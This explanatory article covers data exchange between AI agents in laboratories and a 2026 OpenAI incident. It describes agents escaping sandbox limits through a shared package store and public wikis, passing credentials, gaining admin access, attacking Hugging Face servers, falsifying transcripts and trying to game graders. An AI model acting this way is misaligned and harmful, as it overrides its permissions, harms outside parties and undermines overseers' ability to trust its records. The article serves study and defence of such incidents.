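# Data exchange between AI systems inside a laboratory: preventing, securing and auditing it

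## What connects AI systems inside a laboratory

Data exchange between AI systems inside a laboratory is the passing of messages, files, passwords or whole copies of a model from one running system to another over the laboratory's own computers. Laboratories arrange some of it on purpose, when they let several systems work on one job. They try to prevent much of the rest, because they learn little from a test of a thousand separate attempts if the systems making them helped one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that between May and July 2026, agents the company wanted to keep apart used an internal software store as a message board. How that could happen depends on what a laboratory's computers run and which services they share.

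### Models, agents and runs

A model consists of a fixed set of arithmetic operations and a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that training has adjusted. In practice, anyone who has this file can run the model on suitable hardware, with or without the laboratory's consent. Each running copy is called an instance, and a laboratory can start as many instances from one file as its processors can support.

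An instance by itself only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, an ordinary program that reads the instance's output, carries out requests such as "run this command" and returns the results. An instance that uses tools in this way over many steps is an agent. Its work on one task, from start to end, is a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a single attempt at a task a "trial" and the complete record of it, including the reasoning, tool calls and their results, a "transcript".

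The commands execute in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the run. Containment matters even when an agent has no malicious intent. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an engineer on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, gives the example of an overzealous agent that tries to obtain full control of its machine just to finish its task. The model's weights are normally outside the sandbox, on servers with graphics processors (GPUs), while the sandbox holds files, tools and sometimes the harness. Commands are sent to the sandbox, and their output is sent back. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a division at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, where one gateway is the only permitted path between the GPU servers and the sandboxes.

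Laboratories run thousands of agents at once mainly for reinforcement learning, which Bhardwaj describes as a loop. A training program gives the model a task, the model responds with a request to execute code, the harness runs the code, and a grader scores the result. The training program uses that score to adjust the weights, and the loop begins again. A single attempt gives little information about how to adjust the weights, so laboratories collect many attempts at many tasks. Evaluation follows the same steps without adjusting the weights, and Anthropic advises running several trials per task there too, since a model's output varies from one run to the next.

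Huang and colleagues report that one DeepSeek job may request about 32,000 sandboxes, and that a production unit of about 160 machines has carried roughly 380,000 at its peak and about three million in a day. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones, desktops and browsers, reports up to 10,000 in parallel. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the cybersecurity evaluation behind the July events.

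Such crowding is possible because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model's next output. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, at most 5% of the processor capacity they request, so one machine can hold up to 3,200 of the lighter kind. Hundreds of unrelated runs therefore share a machine. These runs may also serve different purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a service that supplies sandboxes for training, evaluation and producing synthetic data through one interface.

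### The network underneath

The sandboxes run on an internal network of machines and services. A shared service is an internal system that many sandboxes can reach. Names and details differ between companies, but the parts below are common.

| Part | What it does | Why a run depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Runs many sandboxes side by side on one physical machine | Supplies processor time, memory and disk |
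| Package store | Keeps installable software | Lets an agent install what its task needs without the public internet |
| Web cache | Fetches or stores web pages under central rules | Gives browsing tasks a controlled view of the web |
| Results store | Keeps finished work and scores | Lets the grader collect the answer |
| Log collector | Gathers commands, output and errors | Lets engineers diagnose failures and look for misuse |
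| Weights store | Keeps the weights | Supplies the GPU servers; the sandbox has no need of it |

A sandbox needs some connection to receive commands and return results, so isolation never means cutting every connection. What else it needs depends on the task. A programming problem may be unsolvable without a particular library, while a short calculation may need nothing more.

The package store began as a protective measure. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that its research sandboxes took software from internal copies so that they would not contact public package registries directly, which reduced outside access and made installation more reliable. Some workloads could also use a web cache, and the restrictions varied between workloads. This arrangement replaces the runs' many separate outside connections with one shared internal service. JFrog Artifactory, the package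 store in the OpenAI case, does not keep its users' activity separate. METR points out that agents could notice one another's software installations before any of them had tried to communicate.

DeepSeek sets network permissions for each sandbox, so a run may, for example, reach one package source but not another. These permissions alone do not separate two runs that are allowed to use the same source.

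The example laboratory is invented and much smaller than DeepSeek's. It has 1,000 isolated runs under way on 50 hosts, 20 to a host. Every sandbox can reach one package store and one results store, and the laboratory holds one terabyte-sized set of weights. A thousand runs make 499,500 possible pairs, of which only 9,500 share a host. The other 490,000 pairs would look separate on a plan of the server room, but both runs in each pair can reach the same package store.

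Agents in some runs are meant to communicate. OpenAI keeps agents isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings, but for a fraction of tasks it turns on features that let an agent delegate work. In those settings, according to its technical report, a model can start a small number of subagents and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool that OpenAI provides. That tool is a permitted channel, a route for data that the laboratory built or approved for the purpose. The same model, with the same weights, may be used in both kinds of run, with only the tools and rules around it changed.

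### What can cross

The most obvious thing that passes between systems is information, such as an answer, a file, an error message or a hint about where to look. This can happen even when the two systems run at different times. Anthropic observed its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the version history left by earlier trials. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the task environments that later agents use. Huang and colleagues describe giving the builders separate accounts and cleaning up leftover data so that reference answers are not passed on with the environment. Once a system has read such information during a run, the laboratory can only discount the result.

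Authority passes between AI systems in the form of a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. A credential is only a short string of characters, but unlike other information, it gives that access to whoever reads it. A copy works as well as the original, and the system checking it cannot detect who is presenting it. During the July events, one OpenAI agent posted 14 user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, in a place where other agents could pick them up. A laboratory can cancel a credential, which it cannot do with ordinary information, but it has to know that someone has copied it.

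The AI system itself can also move across these connections, as weights or as working state. Moving the weights is more serious because a copy on another machine is the same model without the laboratory's monitoring, and cancelling a password does not stop it from running. Their size offers some protection, since the example laboratory's weights take up a terabyte, tens of billions of times the size of a typical credential.

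Working state is what a run has built up so far in the files on its disk, the contents of its memory and the text in the model's context. Laboratories move it deliberately. DeepSeek suspends sandboxes when a training job loses its processors and resumes them later. Bhardwaj describes saved disks that let a run resume on a different machine or let several runs branch off to try different solutions. These disks do not include live memory, but whoever restores one gets the files, the installed tools and any credentials left there, so restoring a disk can transfer access as well as information.

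The boundary between information and working state is not always sharp. METR describes how the agent that had started the main message board gave a dossier of its unfinished research to a newer agent assigned the same task. The older agent transferred only information, not a running process or a disk image, but the newer agent could continue the work much as if it had inherited the older one's state.

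### When an exchange is unauthorised

An unauthorised exchange is any transfer of data between systems that the laboratory's rules do not allow, whatever route it takes and even if it requires no break-in. OpenAI, for example, had given its agents a shared credential for the package store so that they could install software. The agents used that credential to build their first message board and, by the company's account, did not exploit any vulnerability.

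The definition also covers unintentional exchanges. In OpenAI's training, improvised communication often started when an agent left a note for itself in an outside system and another agent later found it. A laboratory may well treat such an accident more leniently than a deliberate message, but both affect the validity of a test in the same way.

Suppose the example laboratory allows no channel between runs. Two isolated runs have permission to use the package store only to fetch software. If one leaves a partial answer there and the other reads it, the exchange is unauthorised even if the answer is wrong or useless.

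Suppose a laboratory approves a collaboration tool so that two agents can split a programming job. One agent finds the hidden tests that the grader will use and sends them to the other through the tool. A control that checks only which channels the agents use would miss this, because the channel is permitted even though the content is forbidden.

In another case, a run is allowed to write to the results store but can read back only its own folder. It finds an administrator's token in a log file and uses it to open another run's folder. The route is ordinary, and an administrator would be allowed to read that folder. The breach is the run's use of someone else's credential, and the results store will record the access as the administrator's.

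A definition based on rules works only if the rules exist. If a laboratory has never decided whether one run may see which packages another has installed, it cannot say whether seeing them is a breach.

### Why laboratories want isolation

The most immediate reason is measurement. Trials that share leftover files or run short of the same memory are not independent, as Anthropic warns, and results from them become unreliable. How unreliable can be worked out with the standard correction for clustered samples. If a share p of n runs succeeds, and the runs fall into groups of m whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the measured success rate is

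p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If a model in the example laboratory solves 30% of its tasks, the standard error over 1,000 independent runs, the usual measure of how far chance may shift the result, is 1.4 percentage points. If the 20 runs on each host influence one another slightly, with a correlation of 0.1, the error rises to 2.5 points, and the 1,000 runs provide only as much information as about 345 independent runs. If the same correlation extends to all 1,000 runs through the package store, the error is almost 15 points, and they provide about as much information as ten independent runs. These figures leave out the simpler distortion that borrowed answers push the score upwards.

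The harm is greater in training, because the score is used to update the model's weights. Huang and colleagues note that an agent may appear to pass a task when it has obtained the answer through an unintended channel. The training program then rewards the agent as if it had solved the task itself, which makes it more likely to use such a channel again.

Exchange also spreads errors and security risks. Many of the OpenAI agents worked for days on the assumption, repeated in their messages, that the scoring program would check how each had arrived at its answer, but OpenAI's version did not. If the runs had been kept separate, each such error would have wasted the effort of only one run. Credentials spread in the same way, and each new holder could use them to gain unauthorized access.

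Finally, a group of agents can do things that one agent cannot. Suppose each of the example laboratory's 1,000 runs has one chance in a thousand of finding a way out of its sandbox. If the runs are isolated, the laboratory should expect one escape on average. If the first run to escape can tell the others how, and all of them can and do follow, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 get out, which makes 632 escapes on average. The arithmetic is crude, but it shows how a risk that looks tolerable for a single run can become intolerable for connected runs. It also counts only copying, and agents can divide labour too. METR judged that the agents on the message board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, partly because some were willing to wreck their own runs to gain information for the rest. METR added that the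 difficulty of those milestones is hard to establish without further experiments, and that in the period it examined, the group never found the general way around the scorer that the agents were looking for.

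## The OpenAI message-board case of 2026

OpenAI's package store had held at least one earlier message board before the one that METR examined in July 2026, and agents had by then been leaving their own material in the store for almost three months. The earliest trace that OpenAI has confirmed is a file from 20 April. The company lists this file in a table of events but does not describe the run that produced it, and its narrative begins on 8 May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports a third date, 7 May, from a talk by two OpenAI employees at the Black Hat security conference. On the evidence so far, agents first wrote to the store about three weeks before any of them used it to contact another agent.

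### From a stray file to a message board

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried to get out through the package store. The attempt failed but left a file there, which was not a message to anyone.

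Four days later, an agent in another training run lacked a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents probing the store had begun to find such notes, and they used the shared credential for installing software to add their own requests and replies.

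The exchange soon went beyond missing files. By 26 May agents had reached the public internet through the store, partly by using what other agents had posted. On 26 June agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator access to the store. METR read the transcript of the run that OpenAI believes was the first to do this. The agent in that run had noticed along the way that agents with very different tasks were keeping a bulletin board and trying to help one another.

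The traffic grew until the store stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, switched to a rebuilt copy on 6 July and withdrew the shared credential from new research runs. According to the company, the switch erased every message on the old board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The rebuild did not change the models, though. The internal research model had been in training during the weeks the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced improvised communication. Its instances started with an empty store and had a new board within about a day.

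### The board of 8 July

The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

One of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded after hours of work that its flaw could not yield the flag. It had noticed that other agents were using the same package store, and at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July it posted a request for ideas there. Unknown to PHASEONE10841, a few agents had been using another part of the store as a message board since about 17:00, but its board soon overtook theirs.

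OpenAI puts the first entry on the new board at 16:01, seven hours before the time METR gives for the main board. METR mentions that about seven hours before its first message, PHASEONE10841 had discovered that it could write to this part of the store and had made some trial entries. OpenAI's time may well be that of one of these entries, so the two times may be compatible.

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

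The twelve hundred agents that joined the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands in the evaluation, so most of the evaluation ran without it. Those that joined came largely from one part of the test, the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the internal research model. The other 5% or so were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that ran here without its usual cybersecurity filters. About one in ten of the transcripts that OpenAI selected because they contained traces of the main board (122 of 1,196) came from Sol, so Sol may have had a larger share of the board than of the attack. The tendency to join was therefore not limited to one experimental model.

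METR sorted the messages by their wording. The counts below are for 7 to 13 July, and the shares follow from them.

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The agents also exchanged at least 5,161 files, cut into nearly a million fragments. METR could not identify another 75,000 entries and suspects that most are fragments too.

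### How the agents organised themselves

On the first evening most agents asked for help. Each used a name, and METR could later trace nearly every message to the run that wrote it, so a name usually stood for the same agent throughout. In a typical exchange, one agent asked another for attack code that it thought would suit its task. The second replied that its code was for a different program but offered to review what the first had written. Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed teams.

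Over the next day, larger projects took over. About ten hours after the board began, a newer agent with a much larger remaining budget inherited PHASEONE10841's research. It delegated hundreds of assignments, most with one of three goals: substituting an easier version of the program under attack, altering the record of what an agent had done, or interfering with the grading.

METR estimates that the successor's share of all assignments issued peaked at about 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. No single coordinator was in charge of the board. Many recipients passed parts of their work on, and in a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between roughly 15% and 50%.

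Many agents were working on the same files and services and got in one another's way, so they developed rules to prevent it. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared item, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposed step. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner should write to the file. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked it, and agreed to leave the file alone.

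Other agents followed the rules in form only. One announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead before anyone could answer. Another found its work overwritten despite its request to hold off. Nobody could enforce a veto, so vetoes worked only when agents chose to respect them.

New conventions spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent announced a personal mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had become too long to read comfortably, and its mailbox slowly came into use. Later on 10 July a third agent looked at a personal mailbox and copied the arrangement within minutes. Its own mailbox eventually collected 124 entries.

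On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day at least 19 had published keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages. These signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nothing tied the first use of a key to a particular run. At least one agent also seems to have relied on a signed message without checking the signature.

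Some agents were willing to wreck their own runs to help the rest, and this was partly organised. The successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run risky experiments. One recruiter told an agent that its own score was already lost but its experiment could save hundreds of others. Several volunteers did crash or end their runs this way.

Connecting agents makes such experiments attractive. Suppose that, in the example laboratory, an experiment has a 20% chance of ruining the run that performs it, and the result would raise the success rate of each of the other 999 runs by one percentage point. The run itself gains nothing, but the group gains about ten solved tasks on average and loses at most a fifth of one. An isolated agent would have no reason to try the experiment, because it could not share the result.

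This generosity had limits. The agent that had first proposed one series of experiments prepared a more ambitious version near the end of its run. It then decided that the risk to its result outweighed what the others would learn, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

### What the group achieved and where it failed

The group's clearest advantage over a single agent was that it could learn what happened after a run ended. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it never observes the grading. Some agents arranged for information about the grading process to reach the board after they had stopped, and agents that were still running could use it. A lone agent could not have benefited from this, however able or long-lived it was.

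METR's other examples are a matter of degree, because a single agent with enough time might have managed some of them. The agents built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack. They maintained shared tools for reaching the internet, tracked the resets that interrupted their work, and obtained administrator access to the rebuilt store on 13 July. They also found a way to falsify parts of their own transcripts, which affects how far an auditor can rely on those records. Nobody has published a comparison with similar agents working alone, and METR finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

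Several of the projects failed. METR never saw the agents get the store to deliver one of their easier programs instead of the original. OpenAI confirms that one run replaced a trusted item in the store with its own version, but found no evidence that any other run used it. METR also found no case of an agent removing compromising material from its transcript afterward.

The largest failure was one of judgement. Within hours of the board's start, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task. Most of them held it back because they mistakenly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. An agent that submitted the flag would have passed. Agents even warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, in case seeing it counted against them. The board had spread both the answer and a mistaken reason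 for not using it, and much of the later effort went into a problem that did not exist.

### From the board to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that mistake. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on the site and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. The agents hoped that records of other runs would show how the scoring worked. By then they had reached the public internet through weaknesses in the package store and through a third party's sandbox that they had taken over. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them.

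The next morning the same agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. At about 16:00 UTC another agent ran its own commands there, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrative control over parts of several server clusters. According to OpenAI, agents executed code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

One agent's discovery spread through the board, and hundreds of agents ended up working on it. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were taking part in the attack early on 11 July, and the share passed 90% the same day, although some joined only briefly. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. Agents dropped other projects when they read the news, and coordinators assigned them to separate parts of the intrusion.

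At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process ended them. All eleven agents that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators were inactive by early that day. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. They had copied private benchmark data, including one 731-megabyte file, but METR saw no result that helped them deceive the scorer.

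On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model, in a separate evaluation, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. The two groups did not have to run at the same time or share a model for this to happen. Some of the agents active that day also moved further into OpenAI's own systems, which set off the alert that led the company to stop the evaluation.

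### Two accounts with different limits

OpenAI's report and METR's investigation overlap for less than three weeks. METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. Its remit excluded the boards that agents built during training in May and the events of 19 July. OpenAI's report runs from April to the company's response in late July and focuses mostly on which systems the agents reached and when.

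The figure of 70,000 messages and files covers one board over about five days. METR took it from a single area of the package store. OpenAI estimates that this area held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the store in those days, and METR considers the estimate plausible but did not check it closely. Agents also passed files to each other on outside services. When OpenAI cleared the store on 20 July, it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. No published figure covers all the boards from April onwards.

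The accounts also differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that answer keys mattered less to them. METR's reading fits the record better, since the agents could already generate the flags and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. This matters for prevention because keeping answer keys away from the agents would not have removed their main reason for the attack.

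Where the two accounts agree on the technical course of the attack, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for those details, although it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR had stronger evidence of its own about the agents' behaviour, from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but it could not run the internal research model or search OpenAI's systems directly.

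That arrangement has drawn criticism. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* (2026), an article in Macedonian, reports the computer scientist David Duvenaud's view that outside investigators had only limited access and that other incidents went unreported. METR praised OpenAI's openness and noted that the company had invited it back twice to examine more data.

Outside assessors may get broader access. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Their first assessments concern models during training and internal use, where the earlier message boards arose. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

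### Boards on public websites

While some agents were filling the package store in May and June, others were writing to public websites. Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026) recovered about 18,000 posts and published them in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Most came from DSEwiki, an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers. Von Arx heads the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

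The agents on the wiki had the harmless task of looking up facts on the web, usually to answer a series of five questions. In one case that the researchers reconstructed, an agent believed it had almost 16 minutes for the first question, followed by a pause of more than 43 minutes before the next. Later questions could allow well under a minute. The agents found a way to write to the internet, although the rules only allowed them to read it.

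Many agents received identical questions at different times, so later runs could use answers from earlier ones. An early run worked out an answer and posted it, and a later run copied it almost at once.

The pattern resembles the one in the package store. Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DSEwiki on 24 May, when they posted lists of useful links. On 16 June activity jumped and they began to address one another directly. They also shared ways around their sandbox restrictions. One agent posted a method on 20 June, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked.

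A volunteer from outside the company looked after the wiki. He took the posts for spam and deleted about 100 pages a day, while the agents created about 400. One agent noticed that he was working through the pages in alphabetical order and made a backup that he would reach last. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* (2026), agents also replaced the front page nine times, and he restored it each time. Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) reports that the repairs took about five weeks.

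The agents' activity nearly stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the site. Von Arx and colleagues infer that the company had found the board and intervened. ECO's *Agentes de IA ligados à OpenAI transformaram site alemão num fórum clandestino* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known of the case for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI at first declined to comment on findings it had not seen, and said the events in Germany had nothing to do with Hugging Face. On 5 September it publicly acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) describes renewed questions about the company's openness.

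That acknowledgement largely settles whose agents they were, but the scale is less certain than in METR's case. *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports more than 3,700 agent names and about 13,000 edits in one week. Without transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many runs those names represent, or whether the tasks were part of training or evaluation.

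Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. The wiki tasks required web access, while the ExploitGym agents were meant to have none, and the researchers found no trace of the package-store board on the wiki. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, sees more of a connection. He calls the wiki the true first message board and says the habit of choosing names from the end of the alphabet, which also appears in the July messages, began there.

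The dates do not clearly support the first claim, since the note about the protein file came 12 days before the first successful post on DSEwiki. The shared habit is suggestive, but METR offers a simpler explanation. The tool that agents used to read the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so such names appeared at the top, and PHASEONE10841 may have taken the idea from an item it had seen there. Both explanations could be right if the wiki runs did contribute to training the internal research model, but only OpenAI can establish whether they did.

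Besides DSEwiki, agents experimented on the public sites PublicTestWiki, UseModWiki, Uncyclopedia and TextEditors, according to the iXBT article. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards of various kinds since at least May. METR also cites reports of such boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so no single package store or company's training can explain every case.

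## Removing the reasons agents look for one another

Agents built a new message board in OpenAI's rebuilt package store within about a day of the evaluations resuming, because the rebuild had not removed their reasons for wanting one. OpenAI and METR have since pointed to impossible tasks, very long runs, habits from training and the influence of other agents. Nearly all the evidence comes from records that the two organisations read afterwards. Such records are good evidence of which conditions occurred together, but much weaker evidence of how much each one mattered.

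### Impossible tasks

By OpenAI's count, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If that percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops.

The transcripts suggest how the rest of it arose. METR describes how agents stuck on these tasks often thought of downloading another version of the program or looking for instructions online. This led them to the package store, where they came across the board.

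The impossible tasks were an unintended result of how the benchmark was built. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes taking many of the flaws from automated testing of real software. Such testing shows that an input makes a program misbehave, but not that an attacker could use the flaw to take control, which can be hard even for specialists to determine. In the task given to PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, the program apparently discarded the faulty output before anything else could use it.

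Nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks are impossible, and the available figures measure different things.

| Source of the figure | Tasks | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *ExploitGym*, all published runs | 659 | No agent succeeded through the intended flaw |
| Authors' estimate, cited by METR | About 270 to 360 (30–40%) | The intended flaw cannot yield the flag |
| OpenAI, internal tests | 198 (22%) | No model produced a correct answer |

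OpenAI's figure is probably lower than Wang and colleagues' estimate because the two scored tasks differently. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the agent submits the right flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. OpenAI did not run the second check, so an impossible task would count as solved if an agent captured the flag through a different flaw in the same program. Agents often do this. In the published runs, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 through the intended flaw. Only a task-by-task comparison could confirm this explanation, and some of the 198 tasks may be possible but too hard for current models.

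One way to screen tasks is to keep only those that some agent has already solved. To separate the agents' limits from infeasible tasks, *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents attack programs without seeing their source code, analyzes the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited. But this method needs many attempts. A task that a model solves 5% of the time has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 20 attempts and a 5% chance in 60. The method also discards tasks that would reveal a new and dangerous ability, which cybersecurity evaluations are meant to detect.

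A known solution is better evidence that a task is possible. Some of ExploitGym's tasks on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, come from a collection that includes working exploits, so a laboratory can be sure those tasks are possible. It could reserve its longest runs for tasks with known solutions and try those that may be impossible in short runs with fewer shared services.

Screening will still miss some broken tasks. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every problem has a legitimate solution. Agents therefore also need a way to report that a task cannot be done, and an incentive to use it. If a laboratory scores an honest report as zero, the same as a failure, an agent that only maximizes its score loses no points by trying a forbidden route first.

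Suppose the laboratory gives a reward r for a correct report and 1 for a solution. An agent that puts the chance of impossibility at p, and its own chance of success by any route at s, does better to report when

p × r > s.

Suppose a solution earns 1 and a correct report that a task is impossible earns r. If r is 0.3, an agent that is 80% sure its task is impossible, and has a 5% chance of success, should report it, because the expected reward is 0.24 for reporting and 0.05 for trying. If r is 0.8, an agent that is only 30% sure and has a 20% chance of success will also give up (0.24 against 0.20), and the laboratory loses solutions. The chance of success, s, includes success by forbidden routes, so the reward works only if cheating is unlikely to succeed. The laboratory can grade reports only on tasks whose status it knows, so it would have to mix in some that it has deliberately made impossible.

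The published ExploitGym results suggest that agents may solve fewer tasks when they give up early. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging that a flaw was unusable. It averaged about 14 minutes per task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. These are different models, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference.

A reporting route could also let agents tell someone about misconduct. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some agents saw no way to alert anyone, which a reporting tool would fix. Others thought reporting was not their job, so they would need instructions making it part of their job.

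### Long runs

OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. Because OpenAI set the budgets itself, this link is somewhat better evidence than the link with unsolved tasks, but it has two possible explanations.

Longer runs may have mattered because they gave agents more time to come across the board. An agent with a 1% chance per hour of finding it has a 2% chance in two hours and a 38% chance in two days, even if its inclinations never change. The agents may also have become less scrupulous as they ran out of legitimate ideas. OpenAI reports that they rarely gave up and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time. A shorter run reduces both effects.

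However, a fixed time limit can understate what a model can do. In a test with a six-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved 127 ExploitGym tasks after two hours and 204 by the end. The older Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. A two-hour limit would have barely changed Opus 4.6's result, but it would have missed more than a third of the tasks Mythos Preview solved.

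Instead of stopping runs based on time, a laboratory can pause a run when the agent concludes that its task is impossible. PHASEONE10841 reached that conclusion before it asked other agents for ideas, so this rule would have prevented its request. The rule would not have prevented every board, because a few agents had already started another. It also needs a monitor that recognises when an agent has reached this conclusion, and agents will sometimes be wrong that a task is impossible.

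The timing of runs matters too. The board's self-sacrificing experiments made sense only because agents near the end of their budgets ran alongside agents with time to use the results. In the example laboratory, 1,000 runs with staggered starts would always include both kinds of agent. If all 1,000 started and ended together, and the laboratory cleared the shared services before the next batch, no other agent could benefit from a sacrifice at the end. The drawback is that some machines would stand idle while the last runs finished.

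### What training rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI used AI models to review the stored reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. A laboratory that tracked only the number of incidents would have noticed little change.

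OpenAI believes that agents' habit of looking for one another came from training with its collaboration tool. Agents do better in that training when they work together, and some appear to have applied that lesson in settings without the tool. When an agent found another's stray note in a shared system, it sometimes inferred that other agents were present, and training then reinforced the communication that followed.

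To see how that happens, take a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the training program compares several attempts at the same task. The push that each attempt gives to the weights depends on

its reward − the average reward of the group.

Suppose ten agents in the example laboratory attempt a broken task. Nine work honestly and score 0. The tenth finds the answer in another agent's note and scores 1. The average is 0.1, so the honest attempts each get a push of −0.1 and the tenth gets +0.9. Everything the tenth agent did becomes more likely, including the search for notes. Without the note, all ten would have scored 0 and none would have received a push. Copying the answer also earns no push on an easy task that the other nine solve honestly, because all ten score 1. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on tasks where honest work fails, so a broken task does more harm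 in training than in an evaluation.

OpenAI found real cases of this kind. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a post on a test website a particular update time, which its interface could not set. It took control of its machine to change the time and was also rewarded. This sort of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs.

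The arithmetic explains why agents would look for notes better than it explains why they would write them. The agent that copies an answer gets the reward, while the agent that posted it benefits only if it gets something in return. Yet many agents on the July board helped others to their own detriment. That fits OpenAI's theory about the collaboration tool, where helping is part of the job. One researcher also suggested to METR that training with such a tool could explain why agents treated requests from the board as instructions, but investigating this was outside METR's remit.

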